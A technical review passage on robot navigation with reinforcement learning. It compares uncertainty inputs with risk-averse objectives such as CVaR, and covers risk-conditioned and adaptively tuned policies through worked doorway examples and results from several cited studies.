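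Arce Llobera and colleagues trained a policy for this task with 750 simulated TurtleBot3 robots running in parallel, which took about four hours on a laptop. The policy sets the robot's speed and rate of turn. Its uncertainty input had a correlation of 0.77 with the true position error, but only after correcting for a delay, because the reported uncertainty rises after the robot has lost track of its position. They gave the policy a recurrent layer so that it can respond to the trend in uncertainty as well as the latest value.

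The robot earns a reward for entering new cells, and this reward shrinks as uncertainty grows. When uncertainty is half of a set reference level, a new cell earns a quarter of its normal reward, unless uncertainty is falling. The robot also receives a penalty for high uncertainty and a reward for reducing it.

They compared this policy with one that ignored uncertainty, using 100 runs of up to five minutes in each of three simulated environments. In one environment, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 24% to 11%, but the uncertainty-aware policy visited 14% fewer cells, even though fewer of its runs ended early. In another, the share fell from 3% to 1%, which may be chance, and the uncertainty-aware policy visited 3% fewer cells. In the third, neither policy collided, and the uncertainty-aware policy visited 13% more cells.

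The comparison policy had neither the uncertainty input nor the uncertainty terms in its reward, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The full policy's reward also gives less credit for exploring close to walls, which could reduce collisions even without the uncertainty input. Isolating the input's effect would require keeping the whole reward and replacing only the uncertainty input with a constant.

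### Uncertain surroundings and less precise actions

In 2019, Fan and colleagues combined an uncertainty input with reinforcement learning. Their design also used the uncertainty to set how much the robot's actions varied at random.

A recurrent network first predicts the next laser scan and a variance σ² for each beam. Its training data came from about 25,000 recorded trajectories. In its standard form, the loss for a beam with prediction error e is

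e²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

The first term penalises large errors, but less so when the network predicts a high variance. The second term keeps the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. For a given error e, the loss is lowest when σ² = e², so the variance settles near the average squared error in similar situations. It is about 0.01 m² for a wall that the network typically misplaces by 10 centimetres, and about 0.25 m² for a pedestrian it typically misplaces by 50 centimetres.

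The policy network receives the current scan, the predicted scan and the variances. It outputs the mean action, such as a gentle left turn, and during training the robot's actual action varies around that mean. In ordinary soft actor-critic, the network learns how large this variation should be. Fan and colleagues instead calculate it from a weighted average of the beams' variances, giving nearby objects up to twice as much weight as distant ones.

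The robot's steering therefore becomes less precise near an unpredictable obstacle. A path that barely clears the obstacle will sometimes end in a collision, so the policy learns to aim for a wider gap. Besides giving the policy uncertainty as an input, the design penalizes uncertainty indirectly. Training gradually turns the usual bonus for randomness into a small penalty. Since the policy cannot set the spread of its actions directly, it can avoid the penalty only by steering away from uncertain areas.

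The same navigation network was tested with no uncertainty input, with the predicted uncertainty, and with twice the predicted uncertainty. In the test, a moving obstacle came straight at the robot without avoiding it, which no obstacle had done in training. Without the uncertainty input, the robot drove on as if the obstacle would give way. It eventually braked, but the obstacle still hit it. The robot left more room with the doubled uncertainty than with the predicted value.

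At the entrance to a narrow corridor with no moving obstacles, the order reversed. The robot without uncertainty went through most efficiently. With the normal value it hesitated before going through, and with the doubled value it failed to enter. Unlike GUIDE's comparisons, these tests change the uncertainty signal directly, and they show that the signal affects the robot's behaviour. But the paper gives only example trajectories for these tests, without success rates, and changing the signal also changes the spread of the actions.

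A larger test simulated damaged sensors by masking part of each robot's 180-degree view, leaving 150, 120, 90 or 60 degrees. Twenty robots crossed a shared space, with 50 repeats at each setting. The uncertainty-aware policy succeeded more often and collided less often than a policy that ignored uncertainty, and its lead grew as the view narrowed. At 60 degrees, however, its robots got stuck more often.

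Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on the uncertainty estimate and that a flat laser scan limits the estimate's accuracy. The variance mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because the network learns it from errors in familiar kinds of scenes. In a scene unlike its training data, the network can be wrong and still output a low variance, so other designs add ensembles or dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

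## Whether an uncertainty input can replace a risk-averse objective

An uncertainty input gives the policy more information for choosing an action, while a risk-averse objective changes how heavily bad outcomes count in that choice. Both can keep a robot from driving into a door frame, so an engineer may ask whether the uncertainty input makes the risk-averse objective unnecessary.

### Four robots at the doorway

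We can compare four robots, one for each combination of having or lacking an input for the quality of the position estimate and being risk-averse or not. The risk-averse robots use CVaR at α = 0.2 and evaluate each situation as it arises.

| Robot | Sharp estimate | Poor estimate | Mean return | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no input | doorway | doorway | 5.2 | 8% |
| Risk-averse, no input | detour | detour | 5 | none |
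| Risk-neutral, with input | doorway | detour | 7.2 | 0.5% |
| Risk-averse, with input | doorway | detour | 7.2 | 0.5% |

Without an uncertainty input, a risk-averse objective switches the robot from always using the doorway to always avoiding it. This prevents every collision and lowers the score by only 0.2 points per trip, but the robot also avoids the doorway when its estimate is precise, and in those cases going through is worth 9.4 points on average.

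When the policy takes uncertainty as an input, both objectives lead to the same choices. The doorway's CVaR is 7 with a sharp estimate and −35 with a poor one, and the detour scores 5, so the risk-averse objective picks the doorway in the first case and the detour in the second. Someone who tested only these two robots would conclude that the input had made the risk-averse objective redundant.

The two policies differ again at a lower risk level. With a sharp estimate, the doorway's CVaR is 10 − 0.6/α, which is below the detour's return of 5 when α is less than 0.12. At α = 0.1 it is 4, so the risk-averse robot always takes the detour. Its mean return falls from 7.2 to 5, and its collision rate falls from 0.5% to zero. The robot can use the uncertainty input to work out that its chance of hitting the frame is 1%, but it cannot determine from any position measurement whether that risk is acceptable.

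The input can even make the worst trips worse. Because of the plan reversal described earlier, the risk-averse robot with the input averages 3.625 over the worst fifth of all its trips, while the one without it averages 5. An operator who judges a fleet by that average would be better off without the input, unless the robots can commit to a plan in advance.

### An input that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose that 40% of poor estimates are mislabeled "sharp". Out of 100 trips, 50 have a sharp estimate that is labeled correctly, 20 have a poor estimate labeled "sharp", and 30 have a poor estimate that is labeled correctly. If the robot takes the doorway on all 70 trips labeled "sharp", it collides on 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 of them on average, so the collision probability on a trip with that label is now 5%.

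If the training simulator makes the same mistakes, both robots learn this. At a 5% collision risk, the doorway is worth 7 on average, so the risk-neutral robot still takes it. It collides on 3.5% of all trips and its mean return is 6.4. The doorway's CVaR at α = 0.2 is 10 − 60 × 0.05/0.2 = −5, so the risk-averse robot takes the detour every time. The risk-averse robot stops using the doorway once more than 5% of poor estimates carry the wrong label. The risk-neutral robot would keep using it even if every estimate were labelled "sharp", because the doorway would still be worth 5.2 on average.

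If the errors appear only after training, both robots have learned that "sharp" means 1%, so the risk-averse objective doesn't change what the robot does. Both take the doorway on 70 trips in 100 and collide on 3.5% of all trips.

The guarantee about the average still holds. Collisions are now five times as likely as the robot learned, the largest increase that α = 0.2 allows for, so trips with a "sharp" label return 7 on average, which equals the CVaR the robot learned. But the actual CVaR of these trips has fallen from 7 to −5, and the robot would have taken the detour if it had known this. Risk aversion gives extra weight to bad outcomes that occur in training, so it works best when the training data contain the sensor's mistakes.

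The same weakness appears on real robots. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* reports that a policy trained to do well in the worst tenth of outcomes collided in 1.7% of simulated runs and 8.0% of real ones.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, saw a much larger gap within simulation. Their robot had an uncertainty input and a limit on safety costs. When they trained it among pedestrians who moved out of its way, it collided in 0.9% of runs among such pedestrians and 49.5% among pedestrians who ignored it. When they trained it among pedestrians who ignored it, the rates were 0.1% and 2.9%.

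### The case for relying on the input

If the reward gives every outcome its correct value, and the belief is complete and accurate, then maximising expected return produces the right amount of caution. The robot slows down at a blind corner because its belief includes the possibility that a person is behind the corner, and its reward penalises hitting that person. Adding a risk-averse objective counts the collision twice.

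Over 100 trips with a sharp estimate, the doorway earns 940 points on average and the detour earns 500. The robot with α = 0.1 takes the detour, giving up 440 points to avoid an average of one collision. That choice is right only if the return for a collision should have been below −490 instead of the −50 it was assigned.

An uncertainty input also makes the reward easier to set. Without the input, the best choice between the doorway and the detour changes at a collision return of −52.5, so a small misjudgement near that value can change the robot's route. With it, taking the doorway when uncertainty is low and the detour when it is high is the best plan for any collision return between about −23 and −490. Puthumanaillam and colleagues likewise present the inputs to their boat's policy as a way to avoid tailoring the reward to each task.

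*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) illustrates how much an agent's survival can depend on how it acts on a belief. In its simulation of foraging animals, all agents used the same method to estimate whether a nearby object was food or a predator. "Blind" agents approached whenever food was more likely, "skeptical" agents approached only when the probability of food was above 0.65, and "verify" agents spent energy on a second look when unsure. As the label error rate rose from 20% to 50%, the blind agents' survival fell from about 650 time steps to 200, out of a possible 750. The verify agents survived longest at every noise level, although more of them starved when noise was high.

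The blind agents ignored the stakes, and correcting that mistake doesn't require risk aversion. If being eaten is ten times as bad as a meal is good, an agent that maximises expected return will approach only when the probability of food exceeds 10/11. The 0.65 threshold is a rough version of the same rule.

### Where the reward and the belief fall short

Engineers seldom know what return to assign to a collision. The range of −23 to −490 is wide only because the uncertainty input is accurate. If 40% of poor estimates are mislabelled, the detour is the better choice in every case once the collision return is below −90. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) object to limits on expected cost, partly because it is unclear which cost penalties produce the desired degree of caution.

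The obvious alternative to a risk-averse objective is to correct the reward. A risk-averse objective also requires someone to choose the risk level α, and the doorway robot's behaviour changes at α = 0.12, which would have been hard to guess in advance. A risk level is easier to carry over to a new task than a penalty in reward points, but choosing one still means judging how much harm to accept.

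A network usually receives a compressed summary of the belief, but compression alone is a weak argument for risk aversion. The risk-neutral robot with the unreliable label still made the best use of the label for its own objective, because it had learned during training how often the label was wrong. A summary causes a harder problem when its meaning changes after training.

Yao and colleagues, for example, compute their uncertainty input by predicting where each pedestrian will be and drawing a circle around the prediction. Their program later checks whether the pedestrian was inside the circle. A miss enlarges the next circle by 0.9 of a step size and a hit shrinks it by 0.1 of a step size, so the circles settle at a size where one in ten misses the pedestrian. This is a form of *adaptive conformal inference*. In crowds like those in training, the circles contained 90% to 92% of the true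 positions.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) tested the same kind of circle in a crowd that streamed across the robot's route. The circles contained 77% of positions one step ahead and 73% two steps ahead. Partway through the run, one-step coverage was down to 52%, for a radius that had corresponded to 90% in training, partly because the program caps the size of the circles.

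Uncertainty estimates can also be too high. In *CoCoNav* (2026), which plans routes through crowds, one estimator repeatedly hit its upper bound when conditions changed. With that estimator, the robot took 58.6 seconds to reach its goal, compared with about 29 seconds with better estimates. Risk aversion does not correct this kind of error and would probably make the delay longer.

Errors in the uncertainty input can look much like changes in risk preference. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a vehicle controller built without reinforcement learning. When given near-perfect location measurements, the controller underestimated the combined uncertainty, drove more aggressively and collided in 5% of runs. If the measurements were that good, the larger uncertainty it otherwise received had been acting as a safety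 margin against other errors, so the input already contained a preference for caution.

A risk-averse objective can account for some uncertainty about the model if the predicted returns reflect it. Rigter and colleagues proved that when a robot holds a belief over several possible models, its CVaR equals its expected return against an adversary who can change both the belief and the probabilities of outcomes within each model. Together, these changes can multiply the probability of any run of events by at most 1/α. With α = 0.2, the limit is 5, so an adversary who doubles the probability of a bad model can make a given run of events within it at most 2.5 times as likely. *RACER* (2024) argues that a larger penalty can deal with aleatoric risk but epistemic risk calls for a risk measure on the returns.

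Finally, users may care about the worst trips for their own sake. A company that makes a thousand deliveries a week cares mostly about the total return, which for independent trips stays close to a thousand times the mean. A hospital that would withdraw its only robot after one collision with a patient has to worry about every trip. Arguably, the reward should account for the withdrawal. If this lowers the collision return to −1,000, the risk-neutral robot with the uncertainty input will always take the detour.

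That answer works when the harm comes from a particular event, but Skalse and Abate's theorem rules it out when the harm depends on the total over the whole run. An engineer can get around the theorem by adding a running total to the state, but this changes both the reward and the inputs to reproduce a risk-averse objective rather than removing the need for one.

### Experiments that separate the two

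The clearest test would train all four robots from the doorway table on a realistic task. Few experiments come close to this, and most studies vary only the uncertainty input or only the objective.

Feng and colleagues varied the map given as input to their basic policy, which maximises expected reward. The policy navigated better with the uncertainty-aware map than with one that left out uncertainty. It also did better than with a map that enlarged moving obstacles by a fixed amount, matched to the largest spread the uncertainty-aware map allowed. This second comparison was needed because the robot might have improved simply by keeping further away from everyone.

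Shek and colleagues varied the objective while keeping the inputs the same. When they tightened the limit on failures, their underwater robot took more position fixes and failed less often, so the input did not determine how cautious the robot should be. In *DiffCVaR* (2026), success fell as the researchers removed an adjustable risk level and an adjustable safety margin, but both are ways of controlling caution, so the result doesn't show whether an uncertainty input can replace a risk-averse objective.

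Yao and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of an uncertainty input and a cost limit: neither, the input alone, and both. The cost limit applied to the robot's average intrusion into the areas where people were or might soon be. In each version, a simulated robot used the same network to cross a 12-metre square with 20 pedestrians.

| Crowd | Neither | Input only | Input and cost limit |
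|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| One person in five walks up to twice as fast | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Different model of walking | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| People move in groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |

The percentages are collision rates. The uncertainty input lowered them in every crowd, though in the first two the reduction was small compared with the variation between training runs. The cost limit then removed between 45% and 66% of the remaining collisions. It also slowed the robot, from 13.4 to 17.5 seconds per successful trip in the familiar crowd.

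This limit is not risk aversion in the sense of CVaR. *SoNIC* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, writes the constrained problem as ordinary reinforcement learning with a self-adjusting penalty for each intrusion. The last column therefore supports combining a better reward with an uncertainty input. When Yao and colleagues tripled the limit, collisions rose from 2.8% to 6.2% and the trip time fell from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds, so the robot did about as well as the one with the input alone. They did not test a cost limit without the input. What counts as an intrusion also depends on the uncertainty estimates, so even here the robot's information is not fully separate from the preference set by its objective.

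Li and colleagues changed this method in two steps. They first kept the circles but replaced the average cost with the average cost over the worst 5% of recent episodes. When this average exceeds a budget, the algorithm raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour. They then replaced the circles with ellipses, which can stretch in the direction where predictions tend to go wrong. The ellipses covered more of the true positions with 60% less area.

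| Crowd | Circles, average cost | Circles, CVaR | Ellipses, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the robot's route | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Merges from both sides | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Speeds up partway through | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The new objective prevented more collisions than the ellipses did in the merging and accelerating crowds, but fewer in the crossing crowd. This makes sense because crossing pedestrians produce strongly directional errors, while a sudden change of speed is harder to capture by reshaping a region.

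But each step changes more than one thing. The first also introduces a new cost function and a new rule for adjusting the penalty, so CVaR may not account for all of the improvement. The second changes both the information the robot receives and the regions that enter the training cost. CVaR also only sets the size of the penalty, while the policy itself still learns from average costs.

Rigter and colleagues came closest to the full comparison, using a simulated car that had to reach a destination over four types of road. The travel time on each type was unknown at the start. Some planners kept a belief about these times and updated it during the trip, so a slow stretch of main road changed the predicted time for the next one. The others used average times throughout. The table gives returns over 2,000 trips, where higher is better.

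| Planner | Worst 3% of trips | Worst fifth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, risk-neutral | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| No belief, α = 0.2 | 4.2 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Belief, α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| No belief, α = 0.03 | 20.7 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| Belief, α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

On the worst fifth of trips, the planner with only a belief and the planner with only risk aversion did about equally well, and combining the two at α = 0.2 beat both by at least six points. The combination's mean return was 12 points lower than the risk-neutral planner's. A very cautious planner without a belief scored 26.1 on the worst fifth, almost matching the combination, but its mean return was eight points lower than the combination's. Extra caution can make up for some missing information, but it lowers the return on ordinary trips.

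The objectives can be compared directly, because the risk-neutral planner with a belief is the same tree search with α set to 1. Planners with and without a belief are harder to compare, because those without one use a different algorithm. There is also no risk-neutral planner without a belief. The risk-averse planners build on Chow and colleagues' method of tracking the risk level, which can miss the best policy, so a better algorithm might raise their scores. The car was uncertain about road speeds on a small map, with no neural network involved, which is a different problem from that of a robot that has lost track of its position.

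Rigter and colleagues' second test, a betting game, shows how caution can fail without a belief about the odds. The player starts with 10 and may bet up to six times. The odds are unknown, but the chance of winning averages 10/11. A planner that treats 10/11 as the true chance calculates a 0.8% chance of losing the first two bets. Under the belief, that chance is 5%, because one loss is strong evidence that the odds are bad. At α = 0.03, the planner without a belief kept betting and averaged 0 over its worst 3% of games. The planner with a belief averaged 9.98 over its worst 3%, almost the 10 it would have kept by never betting.

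## Giving the policy a risk level as an input and adjusting it while the robot moves

At the doorway, a robot that has a precise position estimate and maximises CVaR goes through if α is above 0.12 and takes the detour if α is lower. The best level depends on the place and time. A hospital might want α = 0.1 during visiting hours, when a robot that misjudges the gap could hit a child, and α = 1 at night. Engineers could train a separate policy for each level, but each one can take hours to train. A *risk-conditioned policy* takes the risk level as an input, so staff can adjust the robot's caution without retraining. A program can also change the level while the robot moves.

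### One network for many risk levels

Choi and colleagues adapted the distributional soft actor-critic into a risk-conditioned method called RC-DSAC. For each training episode, the program draws the risk level α at random between 0 and 1 and keeps it fixed, so over thousands of episodes the robot practises driving across the full range of caution. The actor takes α as an input because the robot has to drive differently at different risk levels. The critic also takes α as an input, because the return that follows an action depends on how cautiously the robot drives afterwards.

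The program converts the risk level α into 64 numbers, cos(πα), cos(2πα), cos(3πα) and so on, before passing it to the networks. The early numbers change slowly with α and the later ones quickly, which makes nearby levels easier to tell apart. A further layer turns them into 128 factors, each of which multiplies one of the 128 features that the network has extracted from the robot's observations, so the level can strengthen or suppress particular features. NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), the research group's own account of the project, explains that a single number is not a rich enough representation for the policy to generalise well across levels.

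The program learns from stored steps, each recorded in an episode with a particular risk level α. Choi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the level used in training. The *stored* version trains the networks only at the level that applied when the robot recorded the step. The *resampled* version draws a new level each time it reuses the step, so one step can help train the networks at every level. This is valid because α doesn't affect the result of an action the robot has already chosen. A left turn that grazed a chair would have grazed it at any α. The level affects only what the robot does next, and the actor chooses that next action using the newly drawn level.

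They trained one network for CVaR and another for a *power-law* measure, a distortion risk measure that gives the worst fraction p of outcomes the weight

g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a whole number n, the resulting score is the expected return of the worst of n independent trips. At the doorway, n = 2 gives 10 − 60 × (1 − 0.92²), or about 0.8, and n = 3 gives −3.3. Unlike CVaR, this measure gives some weight to every outcome, including the best ones. In training, n ranged from 1 to 3.

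### Collisions and rewards in 50 unseen environments

Choi and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes in 500 randomly generated environments, then tested it for ten episodes in each of 50 new ones. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, or about 140 seconds, and the robot got a new goal whenever it reached the old one, so it could collide several times. In the "narrow" condition, the robot's sensors covered only a cone of about 90 degrees in front of it. In the "sparse" condition, they covered all directions but provided only one range reading in ten.

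The table gives averages per episode. SAC is the ordinary, risk-neutral soft actor-critic. The next two rows come from a risk-neutral network that receives the size of the collision penalty as an input. The single-risk agents each learned only one risk level. The risk-conditioned rows are for the resampled version.

| Agent | Narrow: collisions | Narrow: reward | Sparse: collisions | Sparse: reward |
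|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |
| Penalty input, normal penalty | 1.60 | 494 | 1.23 | 491 |
| Penalty input, doubled penalty | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
| Single-risk, α = 0.75 | 0.72 | 300 | 0.63 | 515 |
| Single-risk, α = 0.25 | 1.05 | 432 | 0.76 | 417 |
| Risk-conditioned, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Risk-conditioned, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| Risk-conditioned, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
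| Risk-conditioned, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| Risk-conditioned, power law, n = 2.5 | 0.48 | 512 | 0.17 | 479 |

The robot collided less often with every risk-conditioned setting than with SAC. With sparse sensing, it collided about once every 12 minutes at α = 0.25, compared with about once every minute and a half with SAC. NAVER LABS still calls the collision rate "disappointing" and attributes it partly to the simulated low-cost sensors.

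One network also did at least as well as several specialised ones. Over the four settings both methods shared, the resampled version averaged 0.64 collisions in the narrow condition and 0.26 in the sparse one, compared with 0.91 and 0.68 for the single-risk agents. The stored version averaged 0.95 and 0.44, so much of the advantage comes from resampling.

Risk aversion accounts for only part of the improvement over SAC. At α = 1 the risk-conditioned policy is risk-neutral, yet it collides 1.15 times per episode in the narrow condition, against 1.76 for SAC. This reduction is about half of the largest that any CVaR setting achieved in that condition, and in the sparse condition the share is three quarters. NAVER LABS mentions a conjecture that predicting quantiles teaches a network more useful features, even when the robot then maximises only the mean. But the stored version has the same kind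 of critic and had 1.59 collisions at α = 1 in the narrow condition, so the critic may not be the whole explanation. Training at many risk levels may also help. A distributional agent trained only at α = 1 would help separate the two effects, but the baselines didn't include one.

In the narrow condition, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25, the most cautious CVaR setting, raised collisions from 0.59 to 0.67, a difference that could be chance. It also lowered the reward by a tenth, which is too much for chance between episodes to explain. The power-law policy, which uses a different risk measure, had fewer collisions and more reward than every CVaR setting in the narrow condition, perhaps because it still gives weight to ordinary progress. In the sparse condition, it had fewer collisions but also less reward than any of them.

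Luck in training may account for some of these differences. Choi and colleagues trained one agent of each kind, and among the single-risk agents the more cautious one collided more often in both conditions. They reported collisions and mean rewards but not the CVaR of the return, so the experiment doesn't show how well each policy did on its own objective.

The two penalty rows are a test of whether a larger collision penalty would have been enough. Doubling it made almost no difference in the narrow condition and cut collisions by a third in the sparse one. Choi and colleagues conclude that distributional, risk-aware methods can be more effective than a larger penalty. But doubling is a mild change, since at the doorway the penalty has to rise from 50 to 290 to match CVaR at α = 0.2. The penalty network's critic also predicts only means, so it lacks whatever advantage the risk-conditioned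 policy already has at α = 1. A fair test would use the same distributional critic for both and try much larger penalties.

On a real robot in a cluttered office, each agent drove a 53.7-metre course once in each direction. SAC collided three times one way and twice the other. The risk-conditioned CVaR policy had no collisions at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75, and it took about as long as SAC. The agents trained for a single risk level never collided, but the one trained for α = 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, while the risk-conditioned policy took 107 and 114 seconds at the same α. According to NAVER LABS, the slower agent wavered from side to side whenever it approached an obstacle. Two runs per agent are too few to rank the distributional agents, and no risk-neutral distributional agent was tested on the real robot.

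### A risk-conditioned teacher for a camera-based robot

Training a policy to take a risk level as an input is harder when the policy works from camera images, because reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience and rendering images is slow and takes up memory. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a teacher policy and a student policy. Their simulated robot has a wheeled base and an arm. In one task it moves its hand to a target while avoiding fixed obstacles and a randomly moving cylinder, and in the other it picks up a cube.

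The teacher learns by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the risk level and information that only a simulator can provide, including an exact height scan of the surroundings. The student also receives the risk level, but it gets depth images instead of the height scan and learns by imitation. At first the teacher controls the robot and only the student's image-processing layers learn. Then the student takes control, and its whole network learns to match the action the teacher would have taken in each situation. When Groom and colleagues tried reinforcement learning directly on depth images in the navigation task, the policy failed to learn.

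Besides CVaR, they used the *Wang measure*, which gives the worst fraction p of outcomes the weight

g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s is the risk setting. At s = 0 it is risk-neutral and gives the doorway its usual 5.2. At s = 1 the collision's weight rises from 0.08 to 0.34 and the doorway scores −10.6. Negative settings make the robot risk-seeking: at s = −1 the collision's weight falls below 0.01 and the doorway scores 9.5.

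In the navigation task, the gap in reward between teacher and student stayed roughly constant across risk settings, at least for the parts of the reward with large weights, so the student had also learned to respond to the risk level. Its overall success was comparable to that of risk-neutral policies. To test whether the risk level affected bad outcomes, Groom and colleagues ran one difficult version of the picking task 800 times, with the cube near the edge of the robot's reach. Risk-averse settings had a better average over the worst fifth of runs. Risk-seeking settings had a higher overall mean because the robot grasped the cube sooner and held it at its goal for longer, though its grasps were sometimes poor. A risk level is meant to control this trade-off, but results from a single arrangement of the task are weak evidence that it does.

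The extreme risk levels worked badly. CVaR policies deteriorated sharply below α = 0.05, probably because so few of the critic's quantiles lie that low, and no CVaR policy learned the picking task. With the Wang measure, the expected behaviour weakened at s = 1 and s = −1, the ends of the training range. The Wang policy at s = 0 also behaved differently from a policy trained only to be risk-neutral, because training at other levels had taken it into different situations. The same may have happened in Choi and colleagues' results at α = 1. All of these tests were in simulation, with an operator or a planning program assumed to choose the level.

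### From an uncertainty signal to a risk preference

A program that sets the risk level needs a signal and a rule for converting that signal into a level. Suppose a separate program receives the quality of the doorway robot's position estimate, but the critic does not. The program sets α = 1 when the estimate is sharp and α = 0.2 when it is poor. The critic always uses the pooled collision probability of 0.08, so the doorway scores 5.2 at α = 1 and −14 at α = 0.2. The robot therefore uses the doorway only when its estimate is sharp, as it would with an uncertainty-conditioned policy.

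The two robots reach this result differently. The uncertainty-conditioned policy learns that collisions are more likely when the estimate is poor. The robot with the rule still assumes 8%, but the rule makes it weigh collisions more heavily, which turns an uncertainty signal into a risk preference. In this example, any α below 0.96 would have worked for the poor estimate, but in general someone has to choose how the signal maps to a risk level, whereas training finds the right response to an input.

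A rule that adjusts α can also count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the critic does receive the quality of the estimate as an input, and the current estimate is middling, with a collision probability of 0.05. The doorway's expected return is 7, so a risk-neutral robot goes through. If the rule lowers α to 0.5 because the estimate is middling, the doorway's score falls to 10 − 60 × 0.05/0.5 = 4, and the robot takes the detour. This reduces its average return by 2 points, although the critic had already accounted for the extra collisions.

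A critic like the one in Choi et al. predicts the returns a robot would get if its risk level stayed fixed. If a program keeps changing the level, those predictions are for a robot that drives differently from the actual one.

### The spread of the predicted return

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, use the critic's predictions to set the risk level. Their robot is a 27.5-gram drone that can fly in four directions at three speeds. It senses obstacles with four laser beams, pointing forwards, backwards, left and right, and cannot detect anything between them. During training, the program drew a new risk level, α, for every episode.

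In flight, the program repeats these steps every tenth of a second:

1. The critic predicts the quantiles of the return for each possible action.
2. The drone takes the action with the highest CVaR at the current α.
3. The program measures the spread of the lower half of the predicted returns for that action. This is V, the average squared distance between the quantiles below the median and the median itself.
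4. It subtracts the previous value of V. If V has risen, it lowers one weight, w₁, by half the increase and raises another, w₂, by the same amount. If V has fallen, it does the reverse.
5. It sets α = 0.1 + 0.9 e^(w₁) / (e^(w₁) + e^(w₂)), which always lies between 0.1 and 1.

Liu and colleagues describe steps 4 and 5 as forecasting, but the rule is simpler than that. The successive changes in V add up to the difference between its present value and its value at take-off, V₀, so that

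α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(V − V₀ − c))

where c is the initial difference between the two weights. The level is a fixed S-shaped function of the present spread. With c = 5, for example, α starts at 0.99, falls to 0.55 when the spread has risen by 5, and is close to 0.1 when it has risen by 10.

Under this rule, a drone that takes off in a cluttered corner treats the spread there as normal and becomes cautious only if the spread grows. The rule also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies V by 100. At the doorway, even a sharp estimate gives a spread of 0.02 × 60² = 72, because collisions make up 2% of the lower half of outcomes. With the constants above, if the robot started in a safe place, α would drop to 0.1 and the robot would never use the doorway. Liu and colleagues set the step size by hand and suggest optimising it.

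They tested the drone in simulation with 2, 6 or 12 obstacles, using 100 random layouts for each number. With two obstacles, the results hardly differed between settings. The results with 12 obstacles were as follows.

| Risk level | Reached the goal | Collided | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
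| Adjusted in flight | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

With 100 runs per row, the adaptive drone's higher success rate than α = 0.25 and lower collision rate than α = 0.1 could both be due to chance. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since it collided about as often as the most cautious fixed setting but took roughly a third less time, both here and with six obstacles. In one recorded flight, the risk level stayed near 1 for the first two seconds, dropped while the drone crossed a cluttered area, and rose again on the way to the goal.

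Liu and colleagues then flew a real drone through three rooms with artificial trees, boards and cylinders. The drone completed all 15 flights with the adaptive risk level and all 15 with α fixed at 0.1, and it was between 14% and 20% faster with the adaptive level. With the risk-neutral setting, it collided on 5 of 15 flights. Fifteen flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 18%. They didn't test an intermediate fixed level, and in simulation α = 0.25 was also much faster than α = 0.1, so the real flights don't show that adjusting the level is better than a well-chosen constant.

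All the drones failed at a U-shaped obstacle, where they hovered in the corner until time ran out. Liu and colleagues think such shapes were rare in training. Changing α could not help, because it only changes how the drone weighs the returns the critic predicts, and none of those predictions led the drone out.

### Distance to the nearest obstacle

Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used a signal that needs no critic. Their simulated boat crosses a 50-metre square of water with round obstacles and whirlpools. It senses its own velocity, the direction of its goal and any obstacles within 10 metres ahead, but not the current, which can push it off course without warning. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, the rule is

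α = d/10 when d is at most 10, and α = 1 otherwise.

The boat is risk-neutral (α = 1) in open water and lowers α near obstacles, to 0.5 at 5 metres and 0.2 at 2 metres. Lin and colleagues trained the critic only at α = 1. At run time the boat picks the action whose predicted returns have the best lower tail, but the critic predicts those returns for a boat that will be risk-neutral from the next step on.

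One trained network was tested with various settings of α in 500 random environments, each with eight whirlpools and ten obstacles. The last row is for a network whose critic predicts only the mean.

| Risk level | Reached the goal | Left the area | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by distance | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| α = 1 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| α = 0.75 | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| α = 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 15% |
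| α = 0.25 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Mean-only critic | 61% | 4% | 35% |

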